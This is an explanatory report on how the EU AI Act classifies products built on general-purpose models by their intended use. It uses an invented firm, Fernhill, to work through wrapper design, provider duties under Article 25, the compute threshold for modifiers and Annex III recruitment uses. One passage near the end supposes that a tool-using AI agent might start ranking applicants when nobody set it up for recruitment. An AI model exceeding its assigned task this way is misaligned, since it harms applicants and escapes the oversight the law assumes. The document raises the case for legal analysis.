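# Classifying AI products by intended use when the underlying model is general-purpose

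## What intended-use rules are and why general models strain them

In product law, an intended-use rule sets a product's legal category, and therefore its seller's duties, according to the use its maker intends. Medical device law works this way in the European Union and the United States. Export controls do in part, and so does the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024. The Act's main duties, which cover testing, documentation and oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system usually falls into that category because of its purpose, such as sorting job applicants' CVs or scoring people for credit. Because most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to these systems, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, a provider's obligations depend heavily on how its intention is interpreted.

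The Act treats products and the models inside them differently. A general-purpose model is a trained model that can do many different tasks and go into many products. An AI system is the product people use, which combines a model with an interface, instructions, data and tools. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Intended purpose matters for the systems. After an amendment in 2026, the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. Firms are therefore classifying their products under rules that no authority can yet enforce.

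### Why product law sorts by use

In 1963 a US court treated a consignment of honey as a drug because the seller had promoted it as a panacea for various diseases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cites the case in the Federal Register (2021), where it explains its current rule on intended use. It also cites the general principle, from a 1935 Senate report on the drafting of the US food and drug statute, that a product's use "will determine the category into which it will fall". The same object can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and a rule based only on the object would have to treat both alike.

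Sorting by intended use also lets regulators check a product before it is sold. No regulator can test a product against everything people might do with it, but if the maker has to commit to a purpose, the regulator can check whether the evidence fits it. The FDA notes that Congress set up review before sale partly because later penalties do not prevent unsafe or ineffective treatments from harming consumers.

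The AI Act borrows this design. Its risk levels are based on an assessment that the legislator and the Commission carried out in advance, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) calls an abstract risk assessment. A provider matches its product against the resulting categories without having to assess the danger from scratch. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) observes that high-risk status depends on the application domain, not the architecture. This is practical because most AI systems pose limited or no risk, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's public guide to the law. A rule tied to the technology would burden all of these systems to control the few riskier ones.

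### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's list of terms, defines intended purpose in Article 3(12) as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider sets out in its instructions for use, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A business that then uses the system in its work is a deployer.

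Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of a system that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but can reasonably be expected, given how people behave or how the system interacts with other systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that misuse is "by definition" outside the intended purpose, so no use can fall under both definitions.

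A product does not become high-risk just because its provider can predict that some customers will use it for high-risk work. Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks from misuse, but only for systems that are already high-risk. It therefore does not apply to a product with a harmless declared purpose, even when a harmful use is predictable.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* advises providers to begin classification by asking what deployers will use the product for "and what uses are reasonably foreseeable". That seems too broad as a reading of Article 3, but it is probably right as practical advice, because the European Commission's draft would count high-risk uses as part of the purpose of a product that its provider presents as good for nearly everything, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle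 the point.

### How a wrapper is built

Many AI products are wrappers, systems made mostly of instructions and an interface around someone else's general-purpose model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to distinguish models from systems. They propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The firm behind a wrapper typically builds or rents those other components and plays no part in developing the model.

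*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how a product assembles a prompt, the text the model will process, each time a user makes a request. The prompt contains the system prompt (standing instructions the product's maker wrote in advance), context such as the conversation so far, and the user's request.

If the product draws on a collection of documents, its software has already cut them into chunks and converted each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content. The software converts the question into a vector too, finds the chunks with the most similar vectors and inserts them into the prompt. In this basic form of retrieval, the model that writes the answer does not help choose the chunks. The product can also use tools, to query a database or send an email, for example. Because the model can only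 produce text, it writes out a call with the right parameters, and the surrounding software, which holds the passwords, carries it out.

The system prompt shapes the product more than any of these other parts. Weber writes that it defines the behaviour, while the model is "in principle interchangeable". Several chat platforms let people save a prompt as a "custom agent", and some run marketplaces for these agents. *LaQual* (2025), a paper on judging the quality of such apps, lists their contents as a name, a description, instructions, a category, developer details and sample conversations. It attributes the rapid growth in their number to the low technical barrier to making them.

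Rewriting a prompt can change how a product is classified. Fernhill, an invented firm with four employees, sells a document assistant to offices. Customers upload files, and Fernhill uses one paragraph of the system prompt to instruct the model to summarise each file in five lines and answer questions about it with page references. Fernhill then rewrites that paragraph so that the model treats the first file as a job description and the others as CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and lists the best first. The product is now an applicant ranker. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, and Annex III, the Act's list of such uses, covers employment. Fernhill rewrites the paragraph again so that the model takes users' symptoms or laboratory results, names the most likely causes and says how soon to see a doctor. The product is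 now a symptom checker, which raises a question under medical device law. The rewrites took an afternoon and left the model, the retrieval software, the upload button and the monthly price unchanged.

Older software did not change purpose so easily. A firm that wanted to sell an applicant ranker had to collect hiring data, program or train a system, and test it, and this work left evidence tying the product to its purpose. The difficulty of inferring an object's purpose from the object itself predates AI. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) recalls a standing philosophical objection to giving artefacts a firm identity, which is that they have many purposes, intended and unintended, and one purpose can take many material forms. Ferrario identifies an AI system partly by its function and treats function as equivalent to the Act's intended purpose for most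 high-risk systems, but warns that this equation needs care for large language models. Fernhill's three versions show why, since the underlying model has the same capabilities in each and only the product's purpose differs.

A customer can also get the ranker without Fernhill's help by typing the ranking paragraph into the original assistant, which leaves even the system prompt unchanged. Checking a product before sale works well when its purpose stays the same and inspectors can roughly confirm the maker's declared purpose from the design. A wrapper may not meet either condition.

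### Four kinds of evidence

Since capability does not settle what a product is for, laws draw on four other kinds of evidence: what the maker says, how the product is designed, what the maker knows, and what users do. In US device law, *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) covers all four in a single paragraph. "Intended uses" there refers to the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling, which is roughly the intent an outsider would infer from the facts.

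A maker's statements about its product are the easiest evidence of intended use to collect and the only kind that reliably exists before sale, but they are also the easiest to fake. The FDA argues in the Federal Register that a rule limited to promotional claims would let manufacturers hide their true intent by omitting claims or making false ones. It cites a case in which a court held that products labelled "incense" and "not for drug use" were drugs, because the overall circumstances showed that the seller meant them as cocaine substitutes. Claims matter most for something like honey, which has no therapeutic effect of its own. A general-purpose model falls between these two examples because it can rank applicants but can also do many other things equally well.

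A product's design can reveal an intended use that its maker doesn't state. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), a law firm's briefing, quotes the FDA's position that a product's characteristics are relevant to whether it is a device. This evidence is often strong for medicines, and the FDA has relied in part on undeclared sildenafil, the active ingredient of Viagra, to establish what a seller's product was for. In a wrapper, the evidence is in the layer around the model rather than in the model itself, such as a system prompt that requires a score out of 100, a results table with a column headed "reject", or a connection to a recruitment database.

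The AI Act's definition fits this evidence poorly. Article 3(15) defines instructions for use as information for the deployer, which excludes the system prompt that Fernhill writes for the model. The prompt might appear in the technical documentation, but the Act requires that documentation only for high-risk systems. A provider that wrongly classes its product as not high-risk may therefore never write the document that would best show the error.

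An inspector would want Fernhill's support tickets as evidence of what the firm knows. If recruiters keep asking how to make the scores stricter, and Fernhill keeps helping them, the words "document assistant" on its website become much weaker evidence of intended use. Under the US rule, it is relevant that a firm knowingly offers a product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. But if a device is already lawfully on the market, knowing that health care providers use it in a new way is not enough on its own to show that the firm intends that use.

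The last kind of evidence is actual use. In a case about latex surgeons' gloves, a US court looked at who the actual customers were and what they did with the product. In another case, sellers had offered unlabeled balloons of laughing gas in the parking lot at a rock concert, and the court remarked that the missing labels might strengthen the case against them. For a wrapper, the equivalent is the usage log, which could be very good evidence. But the log exists only after release, and it records what customers wanted, which is at best a clue to what the seller intended. It also has no obvious place in the AI Act's definition, because every item listed there is something the provider has written or said.

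### Two kinds of failure and who pays for them

Misclassification means a product starts out in the wrong legal category. Fernhill might sell its ranker from the first day as a "document assistant for busy teams", either to avoid the high-risk duties or because none of its four staff had read Annex III. Repurposing is a later change in use that would change the product's category. Fernhill might launch the summariser in good faith and rewrite the paragraph six months later, or a customer might start feeding it CVs. An auditor can prove misclassification from what existed at release, but proving repurposing takes evidence of what happened afterwards, because the release documents may be flawless.

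Product law covered repurposing long before AI. The EU guidelines on dangerous goods in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019) have a category of "migrating products", which are made for professionals but likely to end up being used by consumers. Under general EU guidance, a modified product can count as a new one. Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022), another law firm's briefing, lists three conditions for this: the product's original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee; the hazard is different or the risk greater; and someone is making the product available. The AI Act is stricter about purpose. If a high-risk system has passed its assessment, an unplanned change of intended purpose is enough to make it a new system, with no need to show a greater hazard. Ferrario quotes the recital under which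 the new system needs a new assessment.

General-purpose models have made it easier to change a system's intended purpose, and more people can now do it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a customer company uses it to screen CVs anyway. According to the article, this changes the system's purpose for the company, which may take on a provider's duties without realising it. It is open to doubt whether one employee's unauthorised use should have that effect.

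A product can also be classified too strictly or too leniently, and the two errors harm different people. Over-classification puts a product in a stricter category than it belongs in. If Fernhill's summariser were wrongly classified as high-risk, the firm would need a risk management system, data governance, technical documentation, event logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which might cost more than the product earns. Fernhill would bear that cost first, and its customers might then face a higher price or lose the product.

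Under-classification puts a product in too lenient a category, and most of the harm falls on people who never chose the product. One reason the European Commission gives for the Act is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged in hiring or in a claim for public benefits. An applicant whom Fernhill's ranker puts last probably does not know that the ranker exists. A patient whom the symptom checker wrongly reassures knows where the advice came from, but may not know that nobody tested the checker for that use. Under-classification also disadvantages competitors that paid to comply.

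Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the provider classifies its own system and the authorities supervise. The provider therefore bears the burden of over-classification directly, while most of the harm from under-classification falls on others. Even honest providers will tend to resolve doubtful cases leniently unless fines, liability or a careful buyer's questions shift some of the consequences of under-classification back to them.

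## Deciding what the product is and who answers for it

Before Fernhill can check whether Annex III covers its ranker, it has to decide what the ranker consists of. Fernhill built the product around another company's model, and a customer may have connected the product to its own recruitment database. The AI Act sets duties for both the model and the system, which can have different providers. A firm that confuses the two may prepare for its supplier's duties and overlook its own.

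### Separate duties for models and systems

The provider of a general-purpose model must document how it developed the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must also tell firms that build on the model about its intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, what they need to integrate it, and its training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. National market surveillance authorities, not the Commission, will supervise the duties for high-risk systems.

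The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the same definition of a provider to models as to systems. Offering a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to it, is one way to place it on the market. A company that develops a model and offers it through an API is therefore the model's provider, and a firm that calls the API, as Fernhill does, is a customer. Fernhill may still be the provider of the system it builds with the model. A developer that sells a chat product built on its own model has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider.

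In the Commission's view, a firm can count as the provider of a model as well as of its own product, even if it has never trained a model. This happens when it obtains a model outside the EU from a developer that has clearly ruled out the model's use in the EU, then sells a product built on that model to EU customers. Anyone building a wrapper should therefore check the model's licence for territorial limits.

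### The one-third test

A firm can also become a model's provider by modifying the model. The Act does not specify how large the modification must be. Under the Commission's guidelines, it must lead to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", where systemic risk means the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. As a rough indicator, the guidelines treat a modifier as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

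For many large language models, the guidelines approximate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold for a modifier is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Suppose Fernhill fine-tunes this model, which means training it further, on 50,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each. That is 50 million tokens, or 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Since P is the same in both calculations, Fernhill would have to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. At 1,000 tokens each, that is over five billion CVs.

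A wrapper adds nothing to this count. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. System prompts and retrieval don't update parameters, so Fernhill's total stays at zero regardless of the length of its prompt or the number of customers who run it. The Commission counts more broadly for models with systemic risk, including compute used to generate private synthetic training data, but writing a prompt doesn't qualify as training under that broader count either.

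If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. In the example above, this fallback is about 1/63 of the ordinary threshold, so a firm may face a stricter test if its supplier keeps the compute figure secret. Fernhill's fine-tuning would still use only about 1/1,600 of the fallback threshold.

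The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. A short round of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour considerably, and because the compute threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a firm that does this as a provider. It expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present. A firm whose modification does meet it generally has to document only its own changes and new training data, but if the original model has systemic risk, the firm also takes on the additional duties for such models.

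### Three ways to become a system's provider

Fernhill can be clear of every model duty and still be fully responsible for a high-risk system. Responsibility for systems can also move after release. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online copy of the provision as amended in July 2026, lists three circumstances in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

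- Rebranding: it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- Substantial modification: it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- Change of purpose: it changes the intended purpose of a system "which has not been classified as high-risk", and the system becomes high-risk as a result. This expressly includes general-purpose systems.

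A reseller that sells Fernhill's ranker under Fernhill's name does none of these things. If it sells the ranker under its own brand, it becomes the provider, even if it changes only the logo, though the two firms can divide the obligations differently by contract. Rebranding Fernhill's summariser does not make the reseller its provider, because the summariser is not high-risk. But if the reseller advertises the summariser as a way to shortlist applicants, the advertising alone changes the product's purpose. The drafting is slightly circular here, because Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by the materials "the provider" supplies, and the reseller becomes the provider only by changing the purpose. The reseller's own materials presumably count, since the rule would do very little otherwise.

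A reseller could also add features to the ranker, which may count as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) examines such modifications for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank that received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment and it either changes the system's purpose or affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes together are likely to be substantial.

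Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might extend the tool to every advertised job, retrain it on the past year's applications or lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. How to treat these changes depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, so providers can choose strategically how broadly to define it, as Schnurr points out. A broad assessment costs more at the start but leaves room for later changes.

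How a firm that writes a system prompt becomes responsible depends on what it builds on. If Fernhill calls a model directly, it creates a new system and is its provider from the start under Article 3, so Article 25 isn't needed. If it writes the same instructions for a custom agent on someone else's chat platform, it changes the purpose of an existing general-purpose system. In Schnurr's example, a company uses an API to send a general-purpose system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it hasn't changed the underlying system technically.

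If Fernhill instead built on another vendor's high-risk ranker, selling it under the Fernhill name would be rebranding. Rewriting the ranker's prompt could be a substantial modification. Schnurr lists revised system prompts "that unlock new capabilities" among the changes that may alter a system's risk.

The most disputed case is an employer that tells a general assistant to rank applicants. Rebranding or substantially modifying the assistant makes the employer its provider only if the assistant is already high-risk, so the remaining route is a change of purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues from the draft guidelines that the user decides what a multi-purpose assistant is for, and so defines its intended purpose and may take on a provider's obligations. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, concludes from the same guidelines that the provider determines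 the purpose. The Act's definition supports Mayer Brown, but an employer can still become responsible because the change-of-purpose rule covers cases where someone other than the provider later changes that purpose.

Schnurr finds it unclear whether the rule applies when HR staff rank candidates themselves but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs, and sometimes to compare candidates systematically. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers. A sensible dividing line would be whether the organisation has adopted the new purpose. A recruiter who pastes in two CVs as a one-off has probably not redefined what the assistant is for. But an employer that gives the assistant standing instructions to score every applicant, and tells its recruiters to work from the scores, has done everything Fernhill did except sell the result. The lack of a sale does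 not help the employer, because the Act also covers systems that a firm puts into service for its own use.

The employer's position also depends on how the vendor's assistant is classified. Under the draft guidelines, an assistant that its vendor presents as suitable for nearly everything may be high-risk from the start. The vendor would then be the provider and the employer an ordinary deployer, because the change-of-purpose rule applies only to systems not already classified as high-risk. It is unclear whether "classified" refers to the vendor's label or to the correct legal category. If the vendor has wrongly labelled its assistant low-risk, the employer therefore cannot safely assume that this mistake will keep it from becoming the provider.

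An AI agent that can plan and use tools might start comparing applicants when told to fill a vacancy, even though nobody set it up for recruitment. Schnurr considers the change-of-purpose rule poorly suited to such cases because the rule assumes that someone chose the new purpose.

### What the original provider still has to supply

Once a third party takes over as provider, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system. It still has to cooperate closely with its successor and give it the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply, particularly for the conformity assessment. The 2026 amendment to Article 25(2) made this more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must supply:

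- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes; and
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

Before the amended text came out, Schnurr asked for guidance on which documents and forms of access the duty covers. The new list provides some of that guidance, but the words "sufficient" and "targeted" still leave much to negotiate.

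The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. If Fernhill builds its ranker on a chat platform whose terms clearly forbid high-risk uses, it becomes the provider but cannot demand the platform's help under Article 25(2). Fernhill would then have to show that its product meets the high-risk requirements while knowing little about how the main component works.

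Article 25(4) may help, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. Publicly available open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one in Article 25(2), and Schnurr finds it unclear whether a supplier that has used that opt-out still owes assistance when its system becomes a component. On a literal reading, Article 25(4) covers that supplier, which would leave the opt-out with little effect against wrappers. In practice, a supplier that has forbidden the use can refuse to sign, so Fernhill should get the agreement before it builds the ranker.

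The original provider may not know that its responsibility has ended. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a third party to notify the provider of a modification, and a vendor with many API customers may be unable to monitor what they all build.

### Products made of several systems

A firm could try to avoid high-risk status by dividing its product. Fernhill might split the ranker into a parser that turns CVs into a table, a matcher that compares the table with the job description, and a scorer. On its own, the parser might qualify for the Article 6(3) filter, which exempts some Annex III systems that do only procedural or preparatory work. Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines prevents this by treating several systems as one for classification when they have a combined purpose, or joint outputs, that materially influence a decision about an individual. The same applies to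 agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

Under paragraph 76, a procedural function linked to a high-risk system can still use the filter if it is "genuinely separable" and does not feed outputs that materially influence the individual case. A tool that books interview rooms would probably qualify, but Fernhill's parser would not, because the score depends on its table. Paragraph 90 restates the rule for the component. A system that would otherwise pass the filter cannot use it, and counts as high-risk, if it forms part of such a combination. Paragraph 90 cites paragraph 72 for the rule, but that paragraph concerns the evaluation of natural persons, and the rule is in paragraph 75.

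The software industry association BSA objects to all three paragraphs. Its *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that the maker of a low-risk component could face high-risk duties because a company it doesn't control later built the component into a high-risk tool. Article 25 already makes the company that changes the use responsible, and BSA says that holding the component's maker responsible too would confuse regulators and customers about who is accountable. BSA also says that "genuinely separable" and "material influence" are too vague to apply, and that "material influence" could stretch to an entire business process.

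The wording of paragraph 75 gives this objection little support. That paragraph classifies "the combined system" and does not make each component's maker a provider of the whole. In paragraph 78, the Commission also writes that a provider assesses its system's intended use before placing it on the market, when it usually cannot know what others will later build. If Fernhill buys a general document parser and adds a scorer, the natural reading is that Fernhill is the provider of the combined ranker and the parser's maker is a supplier.

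Paragraph 90 is more of a problem. Read literally, it makes the component itself high-risk, even if no single firm designed the whole combination. But it affects fewer products than BSA suggests, because the filter's exemption matters only for systems that already fall within an Annex III use. A general document parser doesn't need the exemption, so paragraph 90 doesn't affect it. The maker of a parser sold specifically to recruiters does need it, and could lose it when a customer connects the parser to a ranker. BSA's objection is sound for that maker, and the Commission could meet it by limiting paragraph 90 to combinations that the component's own provider intended.

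BSA overstates its case in calling the new provider solely responsible under Article 25, since the original provider and other suppliers can still owe information and assistance. But helping with someone else's conformity assessment is a much lighter duty than carrying one out.

Even a clear rule on what counts as one system would not always identify its provider. Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor's system scores patients' surgical risk, and two other vendors' systems use the score to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its score in an update it had planned for in its assessment. The other two systems now receive scores outside the range their makers validated. No single system has been substantially modified, but the combination has become riskier. Paragraph 75 concerns Annex III uses, so it would not directly govern these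 medical systems, but a chain of recruitment tools could fail in the same way. The employer or consultant who connected the tools is the obvious candidate for provider, but the draft does not settle this.

*Article 96*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 25. The Commission wrote in a footnote to the May 2026 classification draft that it was preparing these guidelines and that they would explain the three triggers in more detail. A search in early December 2026 found no published version.

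## Applying the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses

Once Fernhill knows that it is the provider of a product, it has to work out whether the product is high-risk. Article 6(1) of the AI Act covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices. Recruitment software comes under Article 6(2), which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk. Fernhill can apply it by answering four questions in order:

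1. Is the product an AI system?
2. Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III?
3. If so, does it meet at least one of the four conditions of the Article 6(3) filter?
4. Does it profile people? If it does, the filter is not available.

If the product is not an AI system, or has no Annex III use, Fernhill can stop there. If Fernhill relies on the filter, it must still record its reasoning before release and register the product in an EU database. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the written assessment should describe the intended purpose, explain why the use falls under Annex III, identify the filter condition and explain why the system does not profile anyone.

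### Whether the list covers the product

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to work with some degree of autonomy and that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A wrapper easily meets this definition because the model inside it infers each answer from the prompt. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by a fixed formula probably falls outside it.

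CDT Europe, a digital-rights group, opposes suggestions to exclude systems based on simple statistical methods (linear and logistic regression), according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The group argues that lenders, insurers and welfare agencies can use such systems to make decisions that seriously affect people's rights.

Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area lists specific uses, so a product is not high-risk merely because it is used in one of these areas. The European Commission treats the list as exhaustive unless it formally amends it. Some uses cover only evaluations of natural persons, which excludes a tool that rates companies from their balance sheets.

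In employment, point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) covers systems for managing people already at work, including promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring. The European Commission reads point 4(a) broadly, so that evaluation includes any assessment of a candidate's suitability, merit or potential, as long as it appreciably influences the hiring decision. Under the same reading, recruitment can begin before the employer opens a formal procedure, for example when an agency searches a database for possible candidates.

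Several products connected with hiring still fall outside point 4(a) in the draft, including a tool that flags discriminatory wording in advertisements, a system for general employer branding, an assistant that answers new employees' questions about company policy, and a tool that compares a candidate's CV with a vacancy and suggests changes to the CV. The CV tool makes much the same comparison as an applicant ranker, but the candidate starts and controls it, and only the candidate sees the result. If Fernhill sold nearly the same comparison to employers and to jobseekers, it would therefore have to classify the two products differently.

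### The four filter conditions

The filter exempts systems that fall within a listed use but have little effect on the decisions people make. A system needs to meet only one of four conditions to qualify. The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the filter could be narrower than many providers expect.

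Under condition (a), a narrow procedural task changes the form or location of information without judging it. The Act's recitals mention turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting documents into categories and detecting duplicates. The European Commission adds the examples of software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for, and software that scans visa files and puts each document into a fixed folder such as "travel itinerary". The visa software would lose its exemption if it hid documents, labelled some of them "less useful" or suggested what the officer should do next. A tool that writes job descriptions meets the condition if a recruiter has already listed the tasks and qualifications, but not if the tool comes up with the qualifications itself, because it then helps to decide who can get the job.

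Condition (b) covers systems that improve the result of an activity a person has already completed. The standard example is polishing the wording of a text that a person has drafted. The European Commission also accepts systems that flag contradictions in finished work or link its conclusions to the evidence. A system does not qualify if it proposes a substantially different decision or if its changes would affect someone's rights or their legal or economic position.

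Condition (c) covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns, such as a system that might find that a teacher has graded inconsistently. Such a system can have more influence than the other conditions allow, because a person may revise the original assessment after seeing the comparison. But the European Commission requires that the human assessment be complete before the system runs, and that any later change follow a meaningful human review. The system may not extract criteria from old decisions and use them to propose a new one. In recruitment, a tool that audits past hiring for bias can qualify if it uses anonymised data and is not used on pending job applications.

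Condition (d) covers preparatory tasks, which take place before the assessment begins and typically involve indexing, searching or linking files. The European Commission distinguishes giving general information from judging the case. Software that shows a benefits officer the relevant law and internal guidelines is preparatory, but software that recommends granting or refusing the claim is not. A narrow procedural task can take place before or during the assessment, so some tools will meet both conditions.

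The draft is less clear about systems that meet a condition for exemption but still strongly affect the outcome. According to the European Commission, providers do not assess risk separately once a condition applies. But it also wants them to interpret the conditions in light of the Act's requirement that the system not materially influence the decision. One of its exempt examples is a tool that checks whether an applicant belongs to a bar association. A result of "not confirmed" could end a lawyer's application, so the exemption seems to depend more on the factual nature of the check than on its consequences.

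CADE reports that CDT Europe wants the final guidelines to keep any system that materially influences decisions in the high-risk category, even if it appears to meet one of the four conditions. That would better protect applicants when a seemingly clerical tool is decisive, but it would also bring back much of the case-by-case risk assessment that the conditions let providers avoid.

### The profiling exception

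A system with an Annex III use is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, and the European Commission divides it into three parts: automated processing, personal data, and the aim of evaluating personal aspects of an individual, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using such facts to predict their behaviour is.

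CVs are personal data and AI processing is automated, so whether Fernhill is profiling applicants depends only on the aim of the processing. A product that evaluates applicants will usually fail the filter conditions anyway. The profiling exception matters more when a product evaluates someone else. In one of the draft's examples, a system checks for departures from an employer's past recruitment decisions and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters conducting the interviews. It might otherwise meet condition (c), but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

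### Why adding a human reviewer is not enough

According to the European Commission, a product can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Whether a product has an Annex III use depends only on its intended purpose, which human review does not change. Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight removed a product from the category, a provider could avoid the high-risk rules by complying with one of them.

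In the draft's example of a matching tool, recruiters can override the scores or add their own judgement, but the tool is high-risk because the scores are a primary input to their decisions. In another example, staff formally review the output of a background-checking tool, but in high-volume hiring, applicants the tool labels "high risk" may drop out of consideration before anyone opens their files.

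Human work can still matter under the filter because it shows what is left for the system to do. A recruiter who reads every CV and writes an assessment before the system corrects the grammar supports the provider's case for an exemption under condition (b). Checking a score that the system has already produced does not help that case.

CDT Europe agrees with this principle but says that several of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can remove high-risk status. According to CADE, CDT Europe wants the guidelines to put more emphasis on automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too heavily on a system's output. A provider could misread the example of the bar-membership checker. The stated reason for its exemption is that it only confirms a fact, but a provider might think it is exempt because HR or legal staff follow up any problems it finds. The Commission could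 prevent such misreadings by stating in each example whether the exemption would still apply without the human step. Under condition (c) it would not, because the Act itself mentions proper human review there.

### One recruitment product in four versions

Suppose Fernhill sells four recruitment products to employers, all built on the same model. A single sentence in each product's system prompt or marketing can change its classification.

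| Version | Main instruction | Likely classification | Sentence that changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field extractor | "Copy each applicant's jobs, dates and degrees into these fields." | Exempt through the filter | Prompt: "Add a field for overall fit, from 1 to 5." It becomes high-risk. |
| CV question tool | "Answer only with facts stated in the CV, and give the page." | Probably not high-risk | Website: "Ask who is right for the job." It becomes high-risk. |
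| Ranker | "Score each applicant from 0 to 100 and list the best first." | High-risk | Prompt, in a version sold only to jobseekers: "Rank these vacancies for the user." It falls outside point 4(a). |
| Agent | "Shortlist the ten best applicants and book their interviews." | High-risk | Prompt: "Book an interview for everyone on the recruiter's final list." It probably becomes exempt. |

The field extractor closely resembles one of the European Commission's exempt examples, a system that organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites point (d), the condition for preparatory tasks. Elsewhere it treats converting file formats and sorting degrees into standard categories as preparatory. Fernhill can probably rely on either condition and should explain both in its written assessment. The extractor meets neither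 condition if it includes the field for overall fit, because that field contains a judgement about the applicant.

A search function makes the extractor harder to classify. Under the draft, recruiters can search the exempt database, but a sourcing tool that returns a shortlist based on criteria they enter, such as years of experience, is high-risk. The difference may be that a recruiter who filters a visible column for "at least five years" applies the rule personally, whereas the sourcing tool determines which profiles match. If Fernhill added similarity search, which would list the closest CVs first, the extractor would begin to work like the ranker.

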